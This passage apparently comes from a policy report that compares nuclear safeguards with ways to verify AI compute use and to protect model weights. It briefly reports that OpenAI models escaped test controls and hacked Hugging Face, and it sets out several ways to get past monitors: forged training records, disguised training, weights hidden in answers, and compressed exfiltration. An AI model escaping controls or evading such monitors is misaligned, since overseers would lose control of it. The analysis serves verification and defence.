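An operator could also pad its declaration with pointless calculations or declare the same job several times, much like overstating the plutonium in waste. Inspectors can search for duplicates and use software to look for code that does nothing useful, but Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest form of inflated declaration to detect.

In the *ReplayAudit* trials, the auditor could see the model, the data and the saved states, which no frontier developer would show to a foreign inspectorate. Under the international proposals, the records would go into a trusted data centre and only a verdict would come out, but no data centre that rival governments both trust exists yet. Scher and Thiergart warn that by the time such an agreement is necessary, the code in these records may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, comparable to the locations of its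 nuclear weapons.

### Weights saved during training

For a training run, the most useful records are the copies of the weights that developers already save at intervals. The operator would give inspectors a fingerprint of each copy as it was made. Inspectors could later choose two successive copies, rerun the training between them and check whether the first leads to the second. As Xia and colleagues explain, the record must also include the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, because the weights alone are not enough to rerun the training.

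Sampling could miss a forged history made by joining parts of different runs, because the record would be false only where the parts meet. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment of the record. These tests check that the weights do not jump suddenly between saved copies, that the model shows the strongest memorization of the data it has just trained on, and that its performance improves with compute along a familiar curve. Inspectors can also require the operator to use starting weights and a data order that it can show it did not choose. A forger would then have to produce a convincing history without controlling either.

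These tests rest on rules of thumb about how training normally goes, and researchers have tried them in only a few experiments, so someone may find a forgery that passes them all. Someone diverting plutonium can similarly hide the loss in a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF). But inspectors could recheck a stored training record years later with better tests, whereas a plutonium sample from last year's process is usually gone or altered.

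### Measuring power

Power monitoring does not require the operator to disclose its code to inspectors. Inspectors clamp their own meter to the electricity supply, out of reach of the operator's software, and compare the readings with the declared work.

Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work, but only loosely. The energy per operation depends on the number format, on where in the chip the data sits and on the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing could escape even a perfect meter. In words, their energy limit is

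hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overheads) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

The more work an operator declares, the more hidden work inspectors are unable to rule out. Suppose an honest operation might use anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 units of energy and a hidden one uses 0.9. With 10<sup>27</sup> declared operations, inspectors could not rule out up to 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> hidden ones, and doubling the declared work would double that figure. Watching for longer does not help, because the uncertainty is systematic and does not average out, like the error of a plutonium gauge that is always off by the same 1 per cent.

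Kimpson and his co-authors measured the energy costs on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The table applies their results to the 100,000-chip site.

| Case | Hidden work, as a share of peak capacity | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 116% | 3.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| A hiding schedule that the researchers worked out | at least 41% | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Most restricted case | 5.9% | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

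The worst case exceeds the site's capacity because hidden work could use a faster, less precise number format than declared work. It also assumes that every unknown takes the value most favourable to a cheat, which may be impossible on a real machine. In the most restricted case, inspectors can rerun the declared work under the operating conditions they observed. This leaves 5.9 per cent, which is close to the 6 per cent uncertainty of the instruments that measure plutonium inside Rokkasho's equipment and would be enough for 19 training runs at the European threshold. The calculation also assumes that the declared work happened. A power meter cannot confirm this, so inspectors would need recomputation anyway.

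### Tapping the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, and devices on the cables between them could record it. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the fastest links, which run between individual chips at around a terabyte per second and use proprietary designs. Links between servers are slower and easier to reach, but their traffic reveals less about the computation. Storing all of even this slower traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the devices would have to keep random samples.

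Inspectors could use the sampled traffic to rerun a small part of the work, with the advantage that the operator did not write the record. But nobody has worked out how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared. The traffic includes the model's weights, so the operator would have to check the taps for hidden transmitters. Inspectors would also have to check the taps for hidden gaps in what they record.

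The most developed design monitors data entering and leaving a data centre, rather than data passing between its chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device that would fingerprint all of this traffic, so that inspectors could later demand the original data and rerun the work. They calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, however much traffic there was. They have not built the device, but they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device alone would not stop hidden work inside the site, and they leave taps between the chips to later research.

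### Chips that keep their own count

The most direct way to account for operations would be for the chip to count them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would issue signed certificates of how much computing they had done, and possibly of whether it was training. The operator would reveal very little, perhaps only a total for each job. Counting would also remove the error that comes from inferring operations from energy or time.

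For inspectors to trust the certificates, the chip must run only approved control software, and the operator must be unable to withhold unfavorable certificates. A chip could keep a running count of the certificates it issues, which would reveal any that were missing. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential tests on a model. Counting work on chips whose owner wants the count to be wrong is harder.

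A second, secure processor might instead guard existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe one that would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed box and disable the chip if anyone opened the box. In 2024 they thought that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building the same security into new AI chips would take perhaps three to five years.

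Small errors in a plutonium balance build up as the site grows. Trusted hardware avoids that problem, but a state that learned to forge one chip's certificates could probably forge those of every chip of that design. Inspectors would then see perfect accounts, with no margin of error as a warning. As with a falsified tank gauge at Rokkasho, nobody could calculate the chance of detecting the forgery.

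### Telling training from serving users

Much of the work in an ordinary data centre is serving, which means running a finished model for customers. If inspectors could reliably recognise training, they could concentrate on the hours when it seemed to be happening.

The electric current of a single chip can show quite well what the chip is being used for. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples. Their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's weights. Disguised training was harder to recognise. One kind of disguise reduced the detection rate to between 48 and 88 per cent, although a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

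Software that learns to recognize training may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Inspectors could instead record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything different, as Scher and Thiergart had outlined. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one chip with a small model. The method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips departing from the recorded pattern together for days, as they should during a large training run.

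The method depends on an accurate baseline, which inspectors would have to record on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson left a permitted kind of work out of the baseline, the monitor raised constant alarms, so inspectors would notice the mistake. When a little training got into the baseline, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can guard against some, but not all, of these failures by running known training as a test. They would also have to examine the operator's code while recording the baseline, which makes the method less appealing.

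Metering a whole building is less intrusive. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations with a meter that took two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1 per cent rate of false alarms.

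Only one of the eight methods tested for hiding the rhythm worked often. It still failed within a day in at least 87 per cent of runs, and in small experiments it at least roughly doubled the compute needed for the same result. The extra compute also makes the run easier to detect by counting chip-hours, because a run that needs twice the compute leaves a gap in the accounts twice as large.

All the power readings in that work came from a model, because measurements from real sites are proprietary. The evidence behind the model is weaker for serving than for training. Some ordinary work, such as processing documents in large regular batches, also has a steady rhythm and would trigger the alarm. An inspector also could not tell from the rhythm how large a training run was, so if an agreement allowed training below a threshold, an alarm would not show whether a run had exceeded it.

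Inspectors can check serving by rerunning a sample of the answers. The software usually picks each word partly at random, so the operator has to record the random numbers it used, and inspectors need a way to allow for the small differences that remain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports tests of two ways to estimate these differences on models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The operator would also have to keep customers' questions, which some companies promise not to store. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days or letting large customers hold their own logs. They estimate that storage would cost only around 0.01 per cent as much as producing the answers.

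### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the chips may spend most of their time generating the model's attempts at practice tasks, which is the same kind of calculation as answering customers' requests. An inspector monitoring the chips' power use would mistake this work for serving customers. The weight updates look like training, but they can run on a smaller group of chips.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the checks on saved weights. Inspectors cannot require a random data order in advance, because the model generates the data during training. Recomputation should still work if the operator keeps every task, attempt and score, along with the random numbers used. If the model searched the web or ran a program during an attempt, the operator also needs to keep the result, since the same search may return something different a month later. The prototypes have not been tested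 on reinforcement learning at anything near the scale frontier developers use.

Inspectors could also compare the amount of text the chips generated with the amount that left the site, since answers go out to customers and practice attempts stay inside. A device like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose could measure the outgoing text. But current models often write long passages of reasoning that customers never see, and developers generate text to train other models, so an honest site would also have a large gap. Inspectors would need records of the text that stayed inside to interpret the gap.

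### One run across many sites

A developer can divide a training run among several data centres, as a state might take 3 kg of plutonium from each of three plants. Suppose it spreads 10<sup>26</sup> operations over a year and 20 sites of 100,000 chips each. Each site then performs 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> of them, or 0.5 per cent of its total for the year. A balance with a 1 per cent error would almost never reveal this at any one site.

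Adding up the balances is of limited help. If the errors at the 20 sites were independent, the smallest detectable run would be about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If every site had the same error, for instance because inspectors had misjudged the efficiency of a common type of chip, it would be about 6.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Random recomputation works much better. If the operators invented records to cover the run, 600 checks across all the sites, or 30 at each, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one invented record. Inspectors would also have to check the hours that operators declared as idle, which they could do with power meters.

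The accounting must also cover small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. At the rate in these examples, 5,000 chips perform about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year, so two such groups would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in a year.

Their most promising remedy is to limit the connections between chips. An operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. At one megabyte per second, a pod could still send out some 250,000 words or word fragments every second. But training runs are usually split in a way that would require the pods to exchange an update for every weight at each step. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, each exchange would take more than 11 days. The slow links would also slow reinforcement learning, because the pods that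 generate attempts periodically need the new weights.

Inspectors could check the limits with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. But developers are learning to train with much less communication, so a limit that works now may be too loose in a few years. A tight limit would also prevent a pod from serving images or video.

### Many small runs

A developer could stay under a compute threshold by stopping a run just short of it and starting a new one from the saved weights. Ten runs of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, each continuing from the last, add up to 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, although none reaches the European threshold. Counting compute per model instead of per run would fix this. Every declared run would have to start either from random weights or from the final weights of another declared run, whose operations would then count towards the new total. Inspectors can check the link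 by comparing fingerprints of the starting weights and the earlier run's final weights, which should match exactly.

Unrelated small runs are harder to handle. Frontier developers run many experiments, and inspectors would probably want to exempt the smallest from detailed records. If an agreement exempted runs below 10<sup>23</sup> operations, an operator could label 10<sup>25</sup> operations of forbidden work as 100 exempt experiments. The agreement would therefore also need to cap the total computing used by exempt runs. At the 100,000-chip site, that cap would have to be well under 1 per cent of the year's computing.

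## Seals, cameras and limits on outgoing data

A compute balance might show inspectors that someone had trained a model, but not where the weights went afterwards. To find that out, they would have to watch the places where developers keep weights. The IAEA does this for nuclear material with its second instrument, containment and surveillance.

### What an intact seal proves

Containment is any feature of a building or container, such as a wall or a bolted lid, that stops people from reaching or moving nuclear material unnoticed. Surveillance is observation by inspectors or recording devices. The IAEA uses both to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement.

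A seal is a loop of wire or optical fibre that runs through the parts of a container, such as a drum and its lid, so that nobody can open it without breaking the loop. Passive seals can be used only once and carry unique markings, which inspectors check on site or in Vienna. Active seals contain battery-powered electronics that monitor the loop and log every opening and closing.

A seal does not keep anyone out, since bolt cutters will remove it. An intact seal shows only that nobody has opened that joint. A thief might have cut through the back of the drum, so inspectors also examine the container and the seal's loop. If the operator filled the drum with dummy material before inspectors first measured it, an intact seal would not reveal the substitution.

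Seals greatly reduce how much inspectors have to measure. In the earlier example of a store with 1,000 cans of plutonium, inspectors had to measure about 160 cans for an even chance of noticing that four were gone. If they instead measure every can once, lock the cans in 50 cabinets and seal the doors, they can cover all 1,000 cans on later visits by checking the 50 seals and the cabinet walls.

A broken seal does not prove that anything is missing, so inspectors measure the material again to find out. In this store, that means measuring 20 cans. Where measuring again is difficult, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures, so that the record continues if one fails.

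### How inspectors use cameras

A surveillance camera typically takes still pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to move the item it monitors. If workers need an hour to lift out a cask of spent fuel, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will photograph them about six times. Over three months, it will take about 13,000 pictures. Software picks out those in which the scene has changed, and inspectors compare them with the movements the operator declared.

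Other sensors cover what cameras miss. Detectors at doorways register radiation from passing nuclear material, and monitors outside a reactor record its power. The IAEA's equipment signs its data cryptographically and reports on its own condition, so staff can detect faults or tampering early. If the state agrees, the equipment sends its data straight to the agency. Otherwise, inspectors collect the data on their visits. The newest systems automatically match sensor events with the operator's declarations and can then notify the operator that it may take an irreversible step, such as welding a canister shut.

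### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges and uranium

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than its comprehensive safeguards agreement required. The IAEA installed cameras in the workshops that made parts for uranium centrifuges. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped implementing its commitments altogether on 23 February 2021.

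Iran and the IAEA then agreed on a stopgap, described in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). The cameras would keep running, but the recordings would stay in Iran under IAEA seal until Iran resumed its commitments. Inspectors could then review them to fill the gap in their knowledge.

The stopgap depended on replacing the memory cards and batteries at least every three months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). It also depended on the equipment surviving. In June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, and Iran took the cameras down. When inspectors saw them in September, one was in pieces and its recording unit was missing, Bloomberg (2021) reported. Iran's atomic energy organisation said the sabotage had destroyed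 the records, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. The IAEA could not install replacements until December and was unsure whether the workshop had made anything in the meantime.

In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove all 27 cameras installed under the 2015 agreement, along with two automatic monitors. As the gap in monitoring grew, the agency became less confident that it could reconstruct the missing records.

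| Report | Time without the cameras | The IAEA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Just beginning | It might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks |
| November 2022 | Five months | A new baseline would take considerable time and remain uncertain |
| September 2025 | Over three years | It will not be able to restore continuity |

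According to the November 2022 report, inspectors would have to compare the stored recordings with Iran's declarations and production records, and would have no recordings for the months without cameras. In a sealed store, inspectors can repair a broken record by measuring the contents again and comparing the result with the books, but in the workshops the recordings were themselves the independent evidence of how many parts Iran had made. Inspectors who returned could count the centrifuges in the declared halls, which held more than 20,000 in June 2025, but could not know how many others Iran had built and put elsewhere.

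The agency could keep track of the enriched uranium for longer, because inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure what they produced. Its last estimate, for 13 June 2025, included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 per cent, the full 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

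On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By September the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's uranium, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month, so its check was overdue by the end of July, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

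In November 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The next day Iran ended the arrangement that governed their return. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped. In June 2026 inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium, or on the number of centrifuges. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

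The situation had not improved by late 2026. Iran allowed no inspections in the period covered by the agency's September report, according to a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr again in mid-September but have not returned to any bombed site. In November, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

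The agency had no inspection record for a new Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned their first visit for the next day, when the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

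The uranium record would be easier to repair than the centrifuge record, because uranium still exists and inspectors can weigh it. If they returned and found all 440.9 kg, most of the doubt would disappear. If they found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about one significant quantity, and they might be unable to tell whether the bombs had scattered it or Iran had taken it.

### Why a boundary suits weights better than a balance

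An inventory cannot detect copying because the original stays in place. But a copy stolen over a network must still leave the building, and a monitor on the outgoing connection can detect it. Containment therefore transfers to weights better than accounting does. Weight files are also large, so moving one through a narrow connection takes time, which helps the defender.

The disadvantage is that inspectors cannot fall back on measurement if monitoring fails. After an hour's failure at a plutonium store, they can weigh the plutonium again, but counting the files in a weight store would not reveal whether someone had copied them. The gap in the inspectors' knowledge would be permanent, like the one at Iran's centrifuge workshops.

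The developer can make such gaps much less serious by physically limiting the speed of the outgoing connection. In a ten-minute failure, a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry 750 gigabytes, more than a third of a 2-terabyte file. A link that cannot exceed 1 megabit per second could carry 75 megabytes, about 0.004 per cent of the file. Inspectors could then work out how long an interruption to tolerate, much as the IAEA did when it gave itself three to four weeks in Iran.

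A 2-terabyte file contains 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, and dividing that number by the link speed gives the time to send it. The last two columns use the range of compression that Brown, Rivera and colleagues achieved with stolen weights.

| Outgoing speed | Whole file (2 TB) | Compressed 16 times (125 GB) | Compressed 100 times (20 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
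| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |

At 1 megabit per second, the uncompressed file takes half a year to send, by which time a newer model may have replaced it. But a thief who can compress the weights a hundredfold needs less than two days, so a speed limit has to be set on the assumption that the thief will compress them. Compressing a model takes computing power, and if the thief has to do it inside the boundary, the developer has another chance to notice.

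### What a public service has to send

A training site has little reason to send out much data, but a site that serves customers must send them answers. If a serving site generates a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, the text alone comes to 32 megabits per second. A cap of 1 megabit per second would cut the service to about 31,000 tokens per second. If a thief could use all 32 megabits per second, the 2-terabyte file would leave in under six days, and a copy compressed a hundredfold would leave in about 83 minutes.

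Real services send more than bare text because the software wraps each fragment in formatting. The developer could strip this formatting inside the boundary and add it back outside. Images and video are harder to accommodate. If 10,000 customers each received video at 5 megabits per second, the site would send 50 gigabits per second, enough to carry the whole file in just over five minutes. A developer that wanted a strict limit on its best model would have to generate video with other models, outside the boundary.

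A thief would probably not use the whole connection, because customers would notice if their answers stopped. Someone who controlled the servers could instead send weight data to their own accounts or hide it in the wording of answers. Inspectors or the developer can look for this by rerunning a sample of the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that, for one model with 30 billion weights, such checks cut the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent. If the same held for the million-token service, at most 160 kilobits per second could escape. At that rate, the whole file would take more than three years to send, and a copy compressed a hundredfold would take about 12 days.

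A limit on the speed of outgoing data also needs a limit on the total amount. At 1 megabit per second, almost 4 terabytes can leave in a year, which is nearly two complete copies of the weights. The speed limit protects the weights only if somebody checks what is going out.

### Sealed racks and narrow connections

The boundary of a weight store would consist of an enclosure around the machines, a limited number of cables through it, and a device on each cable that restricts what passes. Incoming data can use a one-way link, an optical fibre with a transmitter outside and only a receiver inside. Outgoing data would pass through a separate, physically slow link. A hardware limit is safer than a software limit, which an intruder who controls the network could raise.

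Engineers could adapt the IAEA's seals to AI hardware, for instance by threading a fibre-optic loop through the doors of a server rack. These tamper-evident seals record an intrusion, and tamper-responding hardware also acts on it. For example, some security chips erase their keys when someone drills into the casing, which would leave a thief with only encrypted weights.

Data centres are harder to seal than plutonium stores because staff often open the machines for repairs. If 5 per cent of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day. With 72 chips to a rack, they would open each of the 1,400 racks three or four times a year. Single-use seals on every rack would be a nuisance, and repairs would break them so often that a broken seal would be little evidence of tampering. It would be better to put cameras and doors with active seals around a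 whole hall, and use software to match each opening with a declared repair, as the IAEA's newest systems match sensor events with declarations.

A network monitor would not detect a technician leaving with a drive. Copying 2 terabytes to a fast portable drive at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. The IAEA's doorway detectors work because plutonium emits radiation, but a drive full of weights emits nothing to distinguish it from an empty one, so guards would have to search people and control every drive that entered or left. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* includes a check of this kind among the duties of an AI inspectorate. Brundage thinks it plausible that some specific but important changes in AI could take only hours or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities might take months. A compressed copy of the weights could leave over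 a fast link within minutes, so boundary alarms would have to cut the connection automatically instead of waiting for an inspector.

### What the laboratories say they do

Anthropic has given the clearest public account of limits on outgoing data. In May 2025, when it introduced its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, it said it had set preliminary limits on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights. It expected eventually to set them low enough to make it very difficult for an intruder to get the weights out before staff noticed. The announcement did not include a figure, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies.

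The best evidence on OpenAI is a July 2025 *Financial Times* report, which described a policy of blocking internet connections unless staff had explicitly approved them. Such a rule restricts where data can go but not how much, so an approved connection could still carry a whole model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework recommends RAND security levels for its models, but those recommendations do not show what limits the company puts on outgoing traffic.

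All of this comes from the companies themselves or from anonymous insiders, and no company has published an outside test of such limits. In one known failure of the controls around a test, OpenAI models escaped and then hacked Hugging Face. The incident doesn't show that the company's weight stores are equally weak, but it is a reason to test limits on outgoing data instead of accepting a description of them.

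### Insiders, earlier copies and many sites

A company will sometimes need to move weights quickly, for example to a new data centre, and an employee who can raise the limit on outgoing data for that purpose can also raise it for a theft. Requiring two people's approval helps unless they collude. Anthropic's 2025 protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

Limits on transfer speed also do little to protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, sending out a gigabyte of training code would take just over two hours, and sending a written description of a new training method would take less than a second.

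The boundary does not cover copies made before the developer set it up. A seal on a can of plutonium is only as reliable as the measurement made before sealing, and nobody can make the equivalent measurement for an existing model because it would require finding every copy. For a new model, the developer can avoid this problem by setting up the boundary before training starts, so that the weights and all their saved copies are created inside it.

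The model then usually has to leave the training site to serve customers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes moving it on encrypted drives, and each receiving site needs a boundary as strong as the training site's. If a developer uses 20 sites and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one site leaks them in a given year is about 18 per cent.

The developer or its government may be the one taking the weights out, so international inspectors would need their own devices on the cables and their own seals on the doors. They would also have to inspect the site for hidden cables during construction, as the IAEA looked for hidden pipes at Rokkasho. Even perfect monitoring of the boundary would not detect a forbidden use of the model inside it.

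### Inspectors as a danger to secrets

Iran argues that inspections now threaten its security. It told the IAEA in November 2026 that it could not discuss renewed monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks. It also complained of an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also claimed inspection findings could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it plan strikes. The four Western governments replied by citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

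The argument is convenient for a government that may be hiding uranium, but it is not absurd, since the plants that Iran had declared to inspectors were among those bombed. A list of the buildings that hold the most capable models would be as useful to an attacker, or to a spy service choosing whom to bribe. Governments would want to know who could read the list before they supplied the addresses.

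The inspectors' equipment is a more immediate risk, because a device attached to the outgoing cable could copy the data passing through. The IAEA has a related problem with equipment that it shares with operators, and sets out procedures in advance to keep its conclusions independent. For weights, the inspectors' device could just count the outgoing data and report a signed total. If it could send only a kilobyte an hour, leaking a 2-terabyte file would take more than 200,000 years. To reassure the operator that the device had no hidden transmitter, inspectors could bring several identical ones and let the operator choose one at random to install and others to take apart.

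A counter would not show whether the outgoing data was text or weights. To check, inspectors would need to see some of the answers and perhaps rerun them on the model, which would bring the inspectors much closer to customers' data and the weights. The operator could instead rerun the answers on sealed equipment that both sides had examined and release only the verdict. But leaving the evidence with the inspected party is dangerous. Iran's stored camera recordings stayed in the country under IAEA seal, and the agency could not use them when it needed them. An AI agreement would therefore have to require the counter's totals and the verdicts to leave the site as they were produced, even if everything else stayed inside.

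## Finding what was never declared

Balances, seals and cameras work only at places that inspectors know about. A state can keep perfect accounts there and do its forbidden work somewhere else. The IAEA therefore distinguishes between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out.

Accurate accounts are no evidence that a state has declared all its nuclear material. Suppose a state declares 500 kg of plutonium and inspectors find exactly 500 kg, but a secret reactor and reprocessing plant have made another 20 kg. The extra plutonium was never counted in the opening inventory or the receipts, so inspectors don't expect to find it in the closing inventory. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero, and would be zero even with better measurements. Similarly, a company could account for all 100,000 of its registered chips while running 10,000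 others in a warehouse that inspectors don't know about.

Carlson and colleagues explain that the IAEA has had a duty to check that states' declarations are complete since it began comprehensive safeguards in the 1970s, but for twenty years it thought it could do little to fulfil that duty. Its procedures assumed that secret plants would exchange material with declared ones, causing anomalies that inspectors could find. If a secret programme was wholly separate, the agency expected inspectors to have nothing to observe, and it thought no government would let them search its territory for hidden plants. It relied on other states to discover such plants by their own means and report them.

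### Iraq's second programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were experimenting with uranium enrichment and had separated a few grams of plutonium. Iraq was also building an undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

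The IAEA learned of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors broad rights of access. They found several enrichment projects, the plutonium experiments and work on a weapon design. Before the war the agency could in principle have demanded a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had no location to name. Foreign intelligence had also missed most of the sites. The coalition that attacked Iraq in January 1991 initially had two nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors eventually found more than twenty.

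### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1992 the IAEA's governing board confirmed that the agency could inspect any location in a state under comprehensive safeguards if it had reason to suspect unreported nuclear activity. Some further reforms, such as unannounced inspections and environmental sampling at declared plants, needed no new powers. The rest needed states' agreement and became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997. Each state signs it as a supplement to its safeguards agreement.

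A state with a protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, nuclear fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors may visit these places to check the declarations. A secret programme needs mines, parts and trained people, so a state hiding one has to make more false declarations and keep them consistent. The wider duty to declare can also reveal activities that inspectors have missed. In 2004, as South Korea prepared its first declaration under the protocol, it disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium four years earlier.

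By the end of June 2025, 144 states had additional protocols in force and 47 with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency will not conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use unless the state has one. Even the agency's basic duty to check that a state's declarations are complete is disputed. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, describe renewed challenges to it and urge the agency and its members to rebut those with no legal basis.

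The agency now also judges each state as a whole. Its analysts compare what the state declares with what inspectors find and with outside information such as trade records and commercial satellite images. Krawec describes a database that twice a day collects news reports, journal articles and social media posts about nuclear activities, which analysts then sort by hand. Planners map a state's possible routes to a bomb and estimate how long the hidden steps would take, using a model secret plant with standard processing times, which experts from member states helped to define. Inspectors concentrate on routes that involve sensitive material and would take two years or less.

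In 2012 several governments objected that judging a state as a whole could lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions. The risk is real, because two analysts can interpret the same satellite image differently, while anyone can check the subtraction in a material balance. But an agency that relied only on material balances would have passed Iraq every year. The IAEA's member states settled the argument in 2014 by requiring the agency to stay strictly within its existing agreements and to consult the states concerned.

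### Why a cotton cloth can expose a secret plant

Environmental sampling lets the IAEA test for undeclared nuclear work without finding the nuclear material. An inspector wipes a wall, a door frame or a machine with a clean cotton cloth, seals it in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium release particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle in ducts and cracks and travel on shoes and tools.

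A uranium oxide particle of that size contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. About 90 million of them are uranium-235 if the uranium is natural, and more than 11 billion if it is weapons-grade. A laboratory can easily tell natural from weapons-grade uranium by measuring the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in a single particle. Cleaning removes particles but does not disguise this ratio in those that remain, because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If a room holds a million particles and workers remove 99 per cent of them, 10,000 are left, and the laboratory needs only a few.

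Inspectors can also date plutonium particles. Reprocessing removes americium, which then builds up again as the isotope plutonium-241 slowly decays, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, but the agency's samples pointed to several occasions over several years. Inspectors could therefore conclude that the declaration was incomplete without having seen the missing plutonium.

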